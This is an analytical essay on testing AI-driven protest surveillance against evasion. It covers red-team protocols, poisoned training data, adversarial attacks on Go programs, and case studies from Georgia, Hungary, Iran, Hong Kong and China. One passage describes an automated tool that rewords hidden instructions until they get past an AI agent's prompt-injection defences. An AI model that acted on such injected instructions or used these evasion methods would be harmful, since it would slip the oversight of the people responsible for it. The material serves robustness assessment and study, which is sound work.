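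To test an AI enforcer against poisoned data, an assessor needs a copy of the operator's whole data pipeline, including its filters and retraining schedule. Testers who do not know the filters can add marked false records to the copy in increasing numbers. After each retraining, the assessor should measure errors separately on ordinary cases and on cases that carry the planted signal, because an average over both could hide a complete failure on the latter. The assessor should also record how long the operator takes to notice the false records and how much clean data it discards while repairing the system.

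The assessor can check face recognition more quickly by running the watchlist search with official photographs alone. If the system finds the organisers as often as before, poisoning their online pictures does not protect them, and the testers can focus on the reports and logs instead.

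## Repeating the tests as both sides adapt

Retraining exposes an AI enforcer to poisoned reports, but it is also how an operator responds to new masks and shirts. Marchers then adapt to the retrained system. A test with a fixed set of disguises measures robustness at only one point in this exchange. It may understate later robustness if the operator trains on those disguises and makes them useless, or overstate it if somebody finds a new one that the test didn't include.

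### Why one round misleads

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. If the developer later changes the defence, testing the changed version requires a new attack.

By 2020 nearly all new defences for image software came with an adaptive test by their own inventors, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and broke all of them. The inventors had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without redesigning it for their own. The attacks by Tramèr and colleagues used no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the inventors had tried, though no single attack would have beaten all thirteen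 defences.

Those attacks altered digital images and assumed white-box access, but the inventors had the same access and still stopped testing too early. An assessor should therefore not let the company that supplies an AI enforcer also supply the opponent used to test it.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) has since done so in at least one field, attacks that hide instructions in text for an AI agent to read. The program rewords the instructions until they get past the defence, and if the developer retrains the defence on those wordings, it repeats the process. The most robust defences in its tests limited what the agent could do with text from outside sources, instead of trying to recognise malicious text. A rough equivalent at the march would be a gate that opens only for people the software has identified, so that a mask keeps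 its wearer out. The authorities would then need a photograph of everyone entitled to pass and a way to stop people climbing over the gate.

The attacker in *AutoDojo* always moves last, as marchers do on the day. Police who keep the footage get another move afterwards.

### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go provides the clearest evidence that high average skill doesn't guarantee good worst-case performance. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human. They trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

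Their first opponent won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without its usual look-ahead search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. Training this opponent took 0.13% of the computing used for KataGo. The researchers then added a rule against early passing and trained another opponent. This one lured KataGo into losing a large ring of stones, and it won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search. It also won more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

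The opponent is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it easily. The ring trick also worked on other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix the weakness. The first, which KataGo's developer had already begun, was extra training on hand-written examples of the ring. The original opponent never beat the resulting program, but after further training, using 8% as much computing as the defence, the opponent won 92% of games.

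For the second, the researchers alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. Each new version of the program soon won more than 95% of games against the opponent it had trained against. But the ninth opponent still won 42% of games against the final program, even when the program searched very heavily. The researchers also trained a fresh opponent that had played none of the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the computing used to train the program. It won 81% of games against the final program when the program searched moderately. When the program searched eight times as many positions, the fresh opponent won only 4%, even after more training.

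The third fix was a different type of neural network, which lost 78% of games to a retrained opponent. Most of the successful attacks used variations on the ring, which a human can handle as easily as the original. The programs had apparently learned to deal with particular rings but not with rings in general.

KataGo's developer kept adding newly discovered tricks to its training, but a newly trained opponent still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the 97% result and describes a faster way to find such weaknesses without training an opponent. More recent versions of KataGo may be harder to beat.

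Go should favour the defender, since the rules are fixed and each side has few legal moves. An AI enforcer on a street has to cope with a much wider range of inputs. But the Go attackers could play as many practice games as they could pay for, and losing had no consequences for them. They were much more like the expert-backed population than ordinary marchers.

Tseng and colleagues also found that stopping any one fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round contest, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. An operator who has seen a disguise can therefore probably counter it with reasonable effort, and the danger lies in disguises the operator hasn't seen.

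### Retraining

The enforcer's simplest response is to update the software, which made the snoods much less effective. Training on captured garments might help more, but Zhang's defended detectors failed badly once the designers had taken the defence into account.

The result of retraining is also easy to misread. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment on software that corrects errors in quantum computers. After retraining, successful attacks on the software's main weak point fell by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. The researchers then trained a new attacker, which succeeded mostly through a different weak point that the first attacker had never used. An operator who reported only the 96% fall would leave out this second weak point.

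Accuracy on ordinary data fell from about 96% to 94.5%. An operator can tolerate that loss once, but similar losses could add up if it retrained after every march.

### More ways to recognise someone

An operator can also stop relying on faces. Cameras can compare people's gait, or match build and clothing from one camera to the next. Phones, number plates and card payments leave records of who was nearby. Anna (2026) notes in *The global net* that even the way a body disturbs Wi-Fi signals can identify a person.

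The protests against pandemic lockdowns in several Chinese cities in November 2022 show how this works. The New York Times reported on a man who went to a protest in Beijing in a balaclava and goggles, and changed his jacket to lose officers who seemed to be following him. His disguise may have worked against the cameras, but the police called him the next day and told him that his phone had been in the area. Twenty minutes later three officers were at his door, though he hadn't told them where he lived.

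The case doesn't provide a success rate, because nobody outside the government knows how many protesters the police failed to find. But it shows why an assessor can't add up the results of separate tests of faces, bodies and phones. Suppose masks cut the chance of identifying an organiser by face to 30%, and the police add gait software that identifies 20% of organisers and phone records that identify 80%. If the three methods fail independently, an organiser escapes them all with probability 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 11%. The police then identify about 27 of the thirty organisers instead of nine. If the organisers leave their phones at home, the police identify about 13.

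Leaving a phone behind is free, but it makes coordination harder. Catalan independence activists partly solved this in 2019 with an app that sorted members into small local groups and released the location of each action shortly before it began. Mushro (2026) reports in *France's Protests Reveal Europe's Expanding Surveillance of Dissent* that Spanish police got the software site GitHub to remove the download. Researchers later documented spyware attacks on at least 65 people connected to the independence movement. Mushro writes that in October 2026 the French government also used app takedowns and spyware on organisers' phones, along with cameras that scan crowds for violence. In both cases the state responded to the way people organised and did not have to improve its face recognition.

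Adding sources also adds mistakes. If the gait software falsely flags 1% of 100,000 marchers, it adds 1,000 false alarms to the 17 from face recognition. Phone records show which phones were near the avenue, but not who was marching. In a city with a million other residents, each with a 2% chance of being nearby during a march, one day's records would include 20,000 bystanders. Records from three marches would identify marchers much better, because only about eight bystanders would appear in all three if their movements were independent, though people who live or work on the avenue would appear every time. So the enforcer's records become more useful as the marches continue, even if the software never changes.

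A ruler needs the cooperation of phone companies and banks to get some of these records, but can use other tools without it. Privacy International's *An Arsenal of Surveillance* (2026) lists equipment that governments use on migrants, including thermal cameras, drones and IMSI catchers, which collect the identities of nearby phones directly.

### Searching the footage later

Police who store video can analyse it later with better software, as the snood recordings showed. They can also trace a masked marcher back through the footage to the railway station, where the marcher may have been barefaced, so a disguise has to work for the whole journey.

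How well stored footage deters people depends on what they expect. A fine that arrives three years later will hardly discourage anyone who has never heard of one, but a few well-publicised cases might frighten people who would otherwise trust their masks.

The law can limit how long police keep the material. *Legislating against concealing identity at protests* (Whetton, 2025) describes a case in which British police held 66 entries recording protest attendance by John Catt, a peaceful anti-war campaigner. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the need to collect such information but found a violation because the police kept it indefinitely. Old footage can also be poor evidence. Privacy International's *Protest surveillance into court* found that prosecutors in many countries use surveillance of protests, and that the material is prone to being presented misleadingly or stripped of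 parts that would help the defence. Neither problem would hinder a ruler who controls the courts.

### Making concealment an offence

The state can also ban disguises, as Italy did in 1975 during a period of political violence and France did in 2019 during the yellow vest protests. Hong Kong and Georgia have banned masks at protests.

Police in England and Wales have long been able to order people to remove face coverings in designated areas. *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a government factsheet, explains that people could obey an officer and then put the mask back on elsewhere in the crowd. Since 29 June 2026, according to Byline Times (2026), concealing one's identity in a designated area has itself been an offence. The maximum penalty is a month in prison, a £1,000 fine or both, with exemptions for health, religion and work.

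An inspector can designate an area if a protest there is likely to involve offences and the designation would help to prevent them. According to the campaign group Liberty, a designation can last up to 24 hours, while the factsheet gives the limit as 48, presumably because police can extend the first period. Cedar News' *London Police Authorise Face-Covering Removal Powers for Sunday's Events* (2026) reports that on 25 October the Metropolitan Police authorised officers to make people remove masks at events in part of London. AFP's *Masks banned at planned UK protests* describes a ban covering both an anti-immigration rally and the counter-demonstration.

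A mask ban makes face recognition more effective because some people will take off their masks and others will switch to makeup or glasses, which are less conspicuous and usually hide less. Whetton objects that a ban also affects people who wear masks for lawful reasons, such as fear of an employer or the police, and that symbolic coverings can be a form of expression.

An AI enforcer can't fine someone for wearing a mask if the mask hides who they are. Software can detect a covered face, but somebody then has to reach the wearer and remove the mask. Enforcing a mask ban therefore depends on physically stopping people rather than deterring them with the threat of a fine. Police made nearly 500 arrests at one British protest on 4 October 2025. A force with that capacity could arrest every mask-wearer if there were 200 of them, but only about 1.5% if a third of 100,000 marchers wore masks.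 So a ban can keep masks rare in a crowd where few people wear them, but it does little once many people do.

The exemptions add to the work, since a camera can't show whether somebody is wearing a medical mask because of asthma. A dictator could drop the exemptions, and robots could make the arrests, but the robots would then have to be good at restraining people who resist.

Police can also act before protesters put on masks. Anna's newsletter links to a report that Indian police used face recognition to find and arrest people on their way to protests.

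### Who adapts faster

How fast each side adapts depends on what it has to change. The times below are rough and come mostly from cases in earlier sections.

| Change | Time | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Improvised trick, such as the marines' cardboard box | Hours | The people using it |
| New printed garment | Weeks or months to design, days to print | One designer, then every wearer |
| Software update | Three to six months in the published cases | One supplier |
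| New cameras | A year or more, as in France | Crews at every site |

If every new disguise works fully until the next update, and every update defeats it fully, then

share of time with a working disguise = *u* / (*u* + *g*)

where *u* is the time the operator takes to respond to a new disguise and *g* the time the marchers take to find another. With a four-month update and a one-month search for a new disguise, marchers have a working disguise 80% of the time. If the operator cuts the update to one month, they have one half the time.

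The operator can distribute changes more easily than the marchers can, because one update can reach every camera overnight while every marcher needs a new shirt. At £20 each, new shirts cost £600 for the thirty organisers and £2 million for a crowd of 100,000. If the operator updates often, a crowd may be unable to afford specialised clothing, while a small group still could. Marchers don't have to replace scarves after an update unless the new software can recognise people from what the scarves leave uncovered.

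Legal checks can slow the operator down. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes a planned independent watchdog for police use of current and future technologies. The watchdog might want to examine a new sensor before officers use it.

How fast each side adapts also depends on what it learns from a failure. Everyone sees when interdiction fails, because a drone either comes towards a marcher or flies past, and the marcher knows within seconds whether the shirt worked. With deterrence, a marcher who hears nothing for a month may have escaped recognition or may still be waiting for a fine. An operator could delay every fine to make it harder for marchers to test what works, though slower punishment may also deter less.

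The operator may learn mostly from disguises that failed, because its engineers can study the garments of marchers it catches but it may have no record of missing the others. It can correct for this by sending its own people past the cameras in disguise, or by comparing the software's count of a crowd with a human count.

### A protocol for repeated rounds

The assessor can simulate this contest by using a red team, a group whose job is to defeat the system. Before the test begins, the assessor sets the number of rounds, each side's budget and the measure of success, and decides which resisting population the red team represents.

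1. The operator freezes the software, thresholds, cameras and rules for responding to alerts, and runs a baseline with people who are not hiding.
2. The red team gets a set time to adapt. It receives only the access and feedback that its population would have. An organised team might learn a week later who got a fine, while an expert-backed one could run a copy of the detector.
3. New volunteers use the team's methods in a crowd that also includes ordinary people. Volunteers who helped to develop a disguise can't take part, since it may suit them unusually well.
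4. The operator gets a set time to update the system, using only the recordings, seized garments and alerts it would really have had.
5. The assessor retests the updated system on ordinary people and on every earlier disguise, then freezes it and lets the red team start again.

If the system is meant to deter people, the assessor should also run each updated version on the stored footage from every earlier round and record how many people in that footage it can now identify.

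Results should include the best method for each person as well as the average for each method. Suppose a scarf hides 12 of 20 volunteers and a lit hat hides 10, with five volunteers in both groups. The methods succeed 60% and 50% of the time, but if each volunteer wears whichever works for them, 17 of the 20 get past. Only a population that can test the methods in private could achieve this, so the assessor should use the combined figure for populations that can.

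The report should give every round separately. With invented figures, three rounds might look like this:

| Round | Bare faces identified | Earlier disguises | New disguises | False alarms per 100,000 people | Days to find the new disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | none yet | 30% | 17 | 10 |
| 2 | 88% | 75% | 35% | 40 | 15 |
| 3 | 87% | 80% | 33% | 90 | 60 |

The three identification rates in the last round average 67%, but the police would never face a situation in which that rate applied. If all thirty organisers wore the newest disguise, the system would identify about ten. The operator has learned to deal with old disguises, but with five times as many false alarms, and has barely improved against new ones.

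Even so, the last column shows progress that an assessor would miss by looking only at the identification rates. If the operator needs 30 days for an update, marchers have a working disguise 75% of the time when finding a new one takes ten days, but only a third of the time when it takes 60 days.

A good result in one round may also mean that the red team got stuck. In the nine-round Go contest, three versions of the program held up fairly well against the opponents trained to beat them and could have seemed robust, but the ninth opponent later beat all three. The assessor should therefore have a second red team, kept away from the earlier rounds, attack the final version of the system from scratch.

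## Comparing test results with real confrontations

Even a fresh red team consists of volunteers who know that nobody will beat them, jail them or freeze their bank accounts. People at real protests face those risks, but evasion there is much harder to measure. Governments don't publish how many people their cameras missed, and they use cameras together with riot police, courts and new laws, so the cameras' effect is difficult to separate from the others.

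An assessor can compare the tests with four confrontations since 2019. Protesters in Georgia and Hong Kong tried to hide their faces, while people in Budapest and Iran mostly broke the rules openly.

### Georgia: fines by camera

On 28 November 2024, Georgia's prime minister announced that the country would not pursue membership talks with the European Union until 2028. Crowds gathered outside parliament on Rustaveli Avenue in Tbilisi within hours, and protesters have come back every day since. The protests reached day 736 in early December 2026, according to Caucasian Knot's *Активисты у парламента раскритиковали качество ремонта проспекта Руставели* (2026).

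Georgia's interior ministry has bought a Russian face recognition system called Polyface since 2013. AlgorithmWatch's *Seen and Silenced* compares camera footage with purchase documents and identifies three ways the ministry may use it. A camera can scan the crowd by itself, holding each visible face for a few seconds. An operator can zoom in on one person and search for them. The software can also raise an alert when someone on a watchlist appears. It compares faces with civil registry photographs, so protesters would gain little from altering their pictures online. The 2024 contract removed an earlier contract's limit of 30 operators working at once.

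Georgia officially has face recognition cameras only at airport and border checkpoints, according to Biometric Update's *Georgia’s surveillance cameras under scrutiny amid anti-government protests*. But a defence lawyer told AlgorithmWatch that a prosecutor had mentioned artificial intelligence in court before a colleague hushed her. Amnesty International's *Anatomy of Repression* (2026) also reports that a police officer testified at a trial that he had used special software to identify an activist in an online video.

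Daily Excelsior's *Russia-like crackdown in Georgia is targeting protesters, rights activists and the media* compares the fines on protesters to automated road tolls, but people still handled part of the process. A lecturer whom AlgorithmWatch calls Nino got a phone call from a judge's assistant, attended a hearing and watched footage of herself crossing the road. Her fine was 5,000 lari (about €1,620), more than twice the average monthly salary. Five months later she found her bank accounts frozen.

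Protesters responded by covering their faces, wearing plain clothes and leaving their whistles and posters at home. Supporters set up funds to pay the fines, but the government seized the funds' accounts and kept raising the penalties. The table combines dates from Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and Caucasian Knot (2025).

| Date | What the state did | What protesters did |
|---|---|---|
| November and December 2024 | Beat protesters, used water cannon and detained at least 486 people | Came in larger numbers |
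| December 2024 | Raised the fine for blocking a road tenfold and introduced fines for covering the face | Kept blocking the avenue |
| October 2025 | Introduced up to 15 days' detention for either offence, and prison for some repeat offences | Moved to smaller streets nearby |
| 6 November 2025 | Lined the road with police | Stopped blocking the avenue after 343 days and marched elsewhere |
| December 2025 | Introduced penalties for standing on the pavement | Kept gathering, although courts soon began jailing people for it |

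Attendance figures are sparse. Local media described the protests of December 2024 as the largest since independence. Newsday reports that thousands marched on the anniversary a year later, but that the usual rallies had become smaller. *Gefilmt, bestraft, zum Schweigen gebracht* (Beridze, 2026), the German version of the AlgorithmWatch investigation, reports that hundreds of people were coming each evening by June 2026, after almost 580 days.

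### How much of the decline the cameras explain

AlgorithmWatch concludes that surveillance broke the movement after physical force alone had failed. The timing partly supports this. Amnesty International found that police violence in late 2024 brought more people onto the streets, because they were angry about what they had seen on television the night before. Beatings alone are therefore a poor explanation for the movement's later decline.

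The interviews support it too. Of the six protesters whom AlgorithmWatch quotes at length, three had stopped going to protests, two went much less often and one still went regularly. Those who cut back mostly gave fines, cameras or the threat of jail as reasons. But six people interviewed for an article about surveillance are not a representative sample, and someone who stopped because they were tired after a year of protests would have been less likely to appear in it.

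Despite the cameras, protesters kept blocking the avenue every night for about eleven months after the fines rose. They stopped only when police stood along the road and detained people who tried to enter it.

The number of early fines also suggests that most protesters escaped punishment. The Georgian Young Lawyers Association counted 2 million lari in fines between December 2024 and March 2025, equivalent to 400 fines of 5,000 lari. Even if only 5,000 people had protested in that time, the fines would have reached at most 8% of them, and the number of protesters was surely much higher. The fines may have frightened people because they were so large and could arrive months later, even though the risk on any one night was small.

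That risk adds up for people who come often. Gota Chanturia, a teacher, received 73 fines totaling 315,000 lari between February and September 2025. A mask that fails one night in fifty would look excellent in a single trial, but if its failures were independent, it would fail at least once for 87% of people who wore it on 100 nights.

Seizing the funds probably mattered as much as the cameras. If 20,000 supporters share the cost of 400 fines of 5,000 lari, each pays 100 lari. Without the fund, the 400 people fined each pay the full 5,000 lari, though the cameras have identified the same number of people. Nino said far fewer people came once the money was gone.

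Some explanations have little to do with surveillance. *Neither Breakthrough nor Suppression* (Kuntchulia, 2026) attributes the stalemate to a divided opposition, security forces that stayed loyal, and repression that limited the protests without eliminating them. People may also lose hope when months of protest bring no political change. Georgia's campaign is unusually long, having now passed 24 months, while the longest of the others on Kuntchulia's list of long protest campaigns in post-Soviet countries lasted 19.

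Large crowds also returned for the second anniversary rally. Euronews' *Tens of thousands rally in Georgia to demand return to EU path* (2026) and Chisholm's *Georgia’s Pro-EU Protests Enter Third Year as Political Crackdown Deepens* (2026) put attendance in the tens of thousands, while Caucasian Knot's *Участники митинга во вторую годовщину протестов в Грузии заявили о готовности бороться* (2026) puts it in the "thousands". Either figure is far above the hundreds who came each night, so many people who avoided the daily protest had not given up protesting. Nino, for example, still went to the larger Saturday marches.

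Chisholm also cites ACLED's count of 1,371 demonstrations in the two years after the announcement, compared with 552 in the two years before. These figures include protests about wages and other economic issues, and they count events rather than people, so nightly attendance could still have fallen sharply.

The cameras probably did reduce attendance at the nightly protests, mainly by making heavy fines, and later jail terms, a realistic threat to people whom no officer had stopped. The evidence does not support a percentage estimate of the reduction. Beridze's article, whose summary credits both physical violence and cameras, fits the evidence better than the claim that surveillance succeeded by itself.

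An assessor also cannot calculate how often Polyface recognised people, or how much masks helped people avoid recognition. AlgorithmWatch reports that the software can identify partly covered faces, and the cameras' pictures were sharp enough to read the text on a protester's phone. But without a count of the masked people the system missed, there is no figure to compare with the 20% identification rate for the line-patterned snood.

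A correct match could also lead to the wrong punishment. Police fined the journalist Mariam Nikuradze four times, for a total of 20,000 lari, for blocking a road while she was, by her account, covering the protests. Amnesty International found that police often fined people for standing in a road that officers had already closed. A face recognition test would count these cases as successes, because the software named the right person. An assessor has to test separately whether the decision to punish was right.

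### Budapest: a ban that few people obeyed

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let police ban Pride marches in the name of child protection and use face recognition to identify people who attended. Participants risked fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and organisers risked up to a year in prison. Police banned the Budapest march planned for 28 June, and extra cameras appeared along the route.

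Face comparison was only partly automated. Police could send camera images to a state forensic institute, which compared them with official photographs, but officers still had to select the images and start proceedings. They could not have identified the crowd in time to stop the march.

Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared the march a municipal event, which he said did not need police permission. Between 100,000 and 200,000 people came, by most estimates, compared with about 35,000 at the largest earlier Pride. Most did not try to hide their faces. Some had never been to a Pride march and came because the government had banned this one.

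Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had said beforehand that police would not break up the march by force. On 7 July police announced that they would not act against participants, because the dispute over who had organised the event might have left them unsure whether it was legal. The authorities did pursue organisers. Police questioned Karácsony as a suspect in August, and in January 2026 prosecutors charged him and asked a court to fine him without a trial. Police also investigated the organiser of a banned Pride march in Pécs in October 2025.

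The size of the crowd may have persuaded the authorities to leave participants alone, but the case doesn't show that they were unable to fine them. Authorities who can't stop a crowd on the day may still be able to fine its members over the following month. If an official needed ten minutes to identify and fine each person, 100 officials could fine 100,000 people in about 21 eight-hour days.

The government also had reasons for restraint. Dozens of members of the European Parliament were among the marchers, Hungary depended on EU funds, and an election was due the next spring. A government with weaker reasons for restraint might have issued the fines. The march is good evidence that people will openly defy face recognition if enough others do the same, but it provides almost no evidence of how well the software would have identified them.

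### Iran: a million warnings

Iran's law requires women to cover their hair in public. After Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police in September 2022, protesters across the country made the headscarf a symbol of the state's control over women. Security forces killed more than 500 people while suppressing the protests. Many women then stopped wearing headscarves in everyday life.

In April 2023 police announced that they would use cameras to identify them. Much of the enforcement concerned cars, because a number plate leads to an owner without any need to recognise a face. Two months later the police published figures that show how enforcement narrowed between a message and a physical penalty:

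| Police action in the first two months | Number |
|---|---|
| Text messages warning car owners | Almost 1,000,000 |
| Messages ordering owners to stop using their cars for a period | 133,174 |
| Cars confiscated | 2,000 |
| Repeat offenders referred to the courts | More than 4,000 |

Police confiscated about one car for every 500 warnings. This ratio shows how much easier it was to send a message than to take a car. It is not a failure rate, because some people received more than one warning, and a warning may have been enough to change some people's behaviour.

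The state later enlisted more people to report women without headscarves. In March 2025, United Nations investigators described an app called Nazer, which police and approved members of the public used to make these reports. The user entered a vehicle's number plate, location and time, and the owner could receive a warning by text message. The authorities had extended the app to taxis, buses and ambulances. The investigators also described drones over Tehran and face recognition at a university gate. Nazer automates the paperwork, but it still depends on people willing to inform on others.

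Women mostly responded by going bare-headed in full view. They had little reason to hide from the cameras, since a woman who only wanted to avoid punishment could do so most easily by wearing the scarf. The state closed cafés and shops that served bare-headed women, prosecuted some of the women and sent the morality police back onto the streets in July 2023. A new wave of street arrests began in April 2024.

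Going without a headscarf nevertheless became common in Tehran and other cities. Parliament approved a law with much heavier penalties, but in December 2024 the Supreme National Security Council put it on hold, apparently because it feared more unrest. The law was still on hold at the start of 2026, but the older requirement to wear a headscarf remained in force. Enforcement varied by place and time, and women could still lose their cars or jobs, or be detained.

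The events of 2026 make it almost impossible to isolate the cameras' later effect. In January, security forces killed thousands of people while crushing nationwide protests that had begun over the economy, and the US-Israeli war on Iran started in February. A change in what women wore after that could reflect fear of soldiers, disrupted policing or a political decision to avoid another conflict.

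Iran's cameras may have detected most of the women who drove past them, so even before 2026 the case did not show that the cameras worked badly. The state had trouble turning millions of observations into penalties that people would comply with, and its leaders hesitated to use the force that stricter enforcement would have required.

### Hong Kong: masks and later arrests

Little is known about what the Hong Kong police automated during the protests that began in June 2019 against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. They had access to video analysis software that could recognise faces, according to press reports at the time, but nobody has established that they used it to identify protesters in the crowds.

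Protesters prepared for facial recognition anyway, wearing masks, opening umbrellas to block cameras and pointing lasers at lenses. On 24 August some of them sawed through "smart" lamp posts, which they believed could recognise faces. The government replied that the posts collected information such as traffic and weather data. The protesters may therefore have run serious risks to disable a system that wasn't there, and tests of evasion don't account for such risks.

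In October the government used emergency powers to ban masks at protests, with a maximum penalty of a year in prison. Thousands of people marched in masks that same night. Police arrested several hundred people under the ban in its first weeks, and courts disagreed over its legality until the top court upheld it in December 2020. The ban did little to make protesters show their faces while the crowds were large.

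Police made most of their arrests in person, and a mask that might work at a distance gives little protection once an officer has hold of the wearer. In November 2019, police surrounded Hong Kong Polytechnic University with more than a thousand people inside. They arrested adults as they came out and recorded the names of those under 18.

Police made more than 10,200 arrests connected with the protests, and the authorities prosecuted nearly 3,000 people. Those arrests equal about 3% of the police estimate for the largest march, on 16 June, and about 0.5% of the organisers' estimate of two million. Most marchers were never arrested, but most had attended peaceful marches that police did not try to stop.

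The cases continued for years. In March 2024 a court jailed twelve people for rioting when protesters stormed the legislature on 1 July 2019. Prosecutors in protest cases used video from security cameras, journalists and social media, and police examined thousands of phones belonging to people they had arrested.

Hong Kong's street protests ended after the pandemic brought limits on gatherings and Beijing imposed a national security law in June 2020, so their end doesn't show that masks failed. Masks may explain why prosecutors didn't charge roughly 7,000 of the people police arrested, but prosecutors may have lacked evidence for many other reasons.

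### Police purchases and unrest in China

Individual cases can't show what would have happened without the cameras. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) tried to estimate this for China by comparing prefectures, large administrative areas below the provinces.

They took 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database that extracts events from news reports. They then searched almost 3 million government contracts issued between 2013 and 2019 for purchases of face recognition by the police and other public security bodies. Purchases rose in the quarter after unrest in the same area.

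That pattern makes a simple comparison misleading. If unrest leads officials to buy cameras, the places with the most cameras will tend to be the most restless, even if the cameras work. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but which officials can't control. In simplified form, they estimated

*U* = *bW* + *cA* + *kWA* + other factors

where *U* is unrest in a prefecture during a quarter, *W* measures how favourable the weather was for protest, and *A* is the amount of face recognition the police had already bought. The effect of better weather on unrest is *b* + *kA*. If *k* is negative, favourable weather brings out fewer protests where police have bought more of the technology.

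With invented numbers, if *b* is 10 and *k* is −2, a spell of good weather adds ten incidents in a prefecture that has bought nothing and six in one that has bought two units. Beraja and colleagues found a negative and statistically significant effect of this kind, which remained when they allowed for differences between prefectures, such as wealth. They concluded that face recognition suppresses unrest, but acknowledged that they could not estimate its effect directly.

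This is the best statistical evidence available that police face recognition reduces protest, but it has several weaknesses. Although officials can't control the weather, they do decide how much face recognition to buy, and a prefecture that buys more may also hire more police, recruit more informers or arrest organisers earlier. Controlling for wealth does not remove those differences, so the technology's apparent effect could come from these other measures.

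Censorship is another problem, because recorded unrest will fall more than actual unrest if officials who buy cameras also get better at keeping protests out of the news. A contract also shows only that the police bought a system, not that they installed it properly, used it on protesters or identified anyone with it.

The method is also most informative about people who are undecided about protesting. Someone who protests on a mild day but stays home in the rain is presumably less committed than someone who has stood on Rustaveli Avenue through two winters. Cameras might easily discourage the first person but barely affect the second. The estimate therefore should not be applied to a mass movement that has already formed. The protests in several Chinese cities in November 2022 took place despite years of police purchases of surveillance technology.

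With those limits, the study fits the Georgian case fairly well. In both, surveillance seems to have made ordinary protest less common without making large protests impossible. Budapest and Iran are consistent with this, because a technology can prevent many small protests and still fail to stop a large one. But small protests can grow into large ones, so a ruler may gain a lot from preventing them.

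### Hiding a few people, exposing many

The tests of masks and clothing measure whether an individual can avoid being found. In Budapest and Iran, most people who defied the rules did not try to hide. They relied on the state being unable or unwilling to punish everyone it found. An AI enforcer can be robust against one of these tactics and still be weak against the other.

As with the fines for wearing masks, a larger crowd lowers each person's risk. If the state can punish *C* people after a march and picks them at random from a crowd of *N*, each marcher's expected penalty is

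*P* × *C* / *N*

where *P* is the penalty for each person punished and *N* is at least as large as *C*. Suppose the authorities can issue 400 fines of 5,000 lari. If people are willing to risk 100 lari, a crowd of more than 20,000 can sustain itself, while a smaller one will tend to shrink as people leave and the risk to everyone else rises.

Kuntchulia describes a similar idea in research on protest, where growing crowds make success seem more likely and repression less likely until participation reaches a tipping point. This would explain how protests in Georgia could draw hundreds of people on an ordinary night and far more on an anniversary, when everyone expects a crowd. But anniversaries also matter to people emotionally, so the pattern doesn't prove that expectations caused the larger turnout.

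Evasion and defiance can interfere with each other. Masks benefit a few organisers, but people join a crowd partly because they can see friends and neighbours in it. Nino told AlgorithmWatch that she became anxious when everyone at the Rustaveli protests wore masks, because she could no longer recognise people. The masks may have protected individuals while making the movement less attractive.

Open defiance protects the crowd better than it protects the leaders. In Budapest, police left the marchers alone, but prosecutors charged the mayor. Georgia's courts imposed long sentences on prominent protesters and opposition politicians, and *The Georgian Dream is fading* (Belansky, 2026) reports at least 90 political prisoners in November 2026. The organisers of the march on the avenue would need concealment even if everyone else could do without it, because a state can punish thirty organisers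 even when it can't punish a crowd of 100,000.

Automation threatens the protection of numbers because it raises *C*. Nino guessed that Georgian officials could once actively watch perhaps 2,000 people and that the new cameras had removed this limit. If software can identify every marcher and take a fine from each one's bank account, *C* equals *N* and a larger crowd no longer reduces anyone's risk. None of the four governments reached that point, but fines collected from accounts come much closer to it than arrests do. An assessor who counts only police or cells would miss this.

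*C* also rises over time, as the Budapest arithmetic suggests. Marchers would have to return repeatedly to maintain a backlog in a system that can collect fines long after a march. The backlog would protect them only if they could bear the uncertainty, which many Georgians could not.

### The people behind each system

In all four cases, governments automated some of the work of watching, identifying or warning people. They relied on humans for nearly all the physical work and many of the decisions.

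| Place | Work done by software | Work done by people |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Scanning crowds, matching faces, probably issuing some fines | Directing cameras, hearing cases, guarding the road, making arrests, running prisons |
| Budapest | Comparing photographs, if police had requested it | Selecting pictures and deciding whether to fine anyone |
| Iran | Reading number plates and sending warnings | Reporting women through the app, towing cars, patrolling, closing businesses, making arrests |
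| Hong Kong | Little that anyone has confirmed | Policing the streets, searching video and phones, making arrests |

The amount of human force was large. In Georgia, JAMnews' *One year on* (2025) reports more than 600 administrative arrests in the first year, in two waves during the autumn rallies of 2024 and after the penalties rose in October 2025. The Public Defender's Office recorded 282 cases of physical abuse in the early protests. Even enforcing the mask rule required officers on the avenue, and Amnesty International published a photograph of police confiscating an activist's medical mask.

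These confrontations show that a camera system can frighten people while loyal police, judges and jailers back it. They can't show whether an AI enforcer would succeed without human cooperation, because no government tried to do without it. If the police, judges and jailers stopped cooperating, the cameras in Tbilisi could still produce a list of names, but nobody would keep protesters off the road or hold them in a cell. Automatic fines might continue as long as the banks and courts cooperated.

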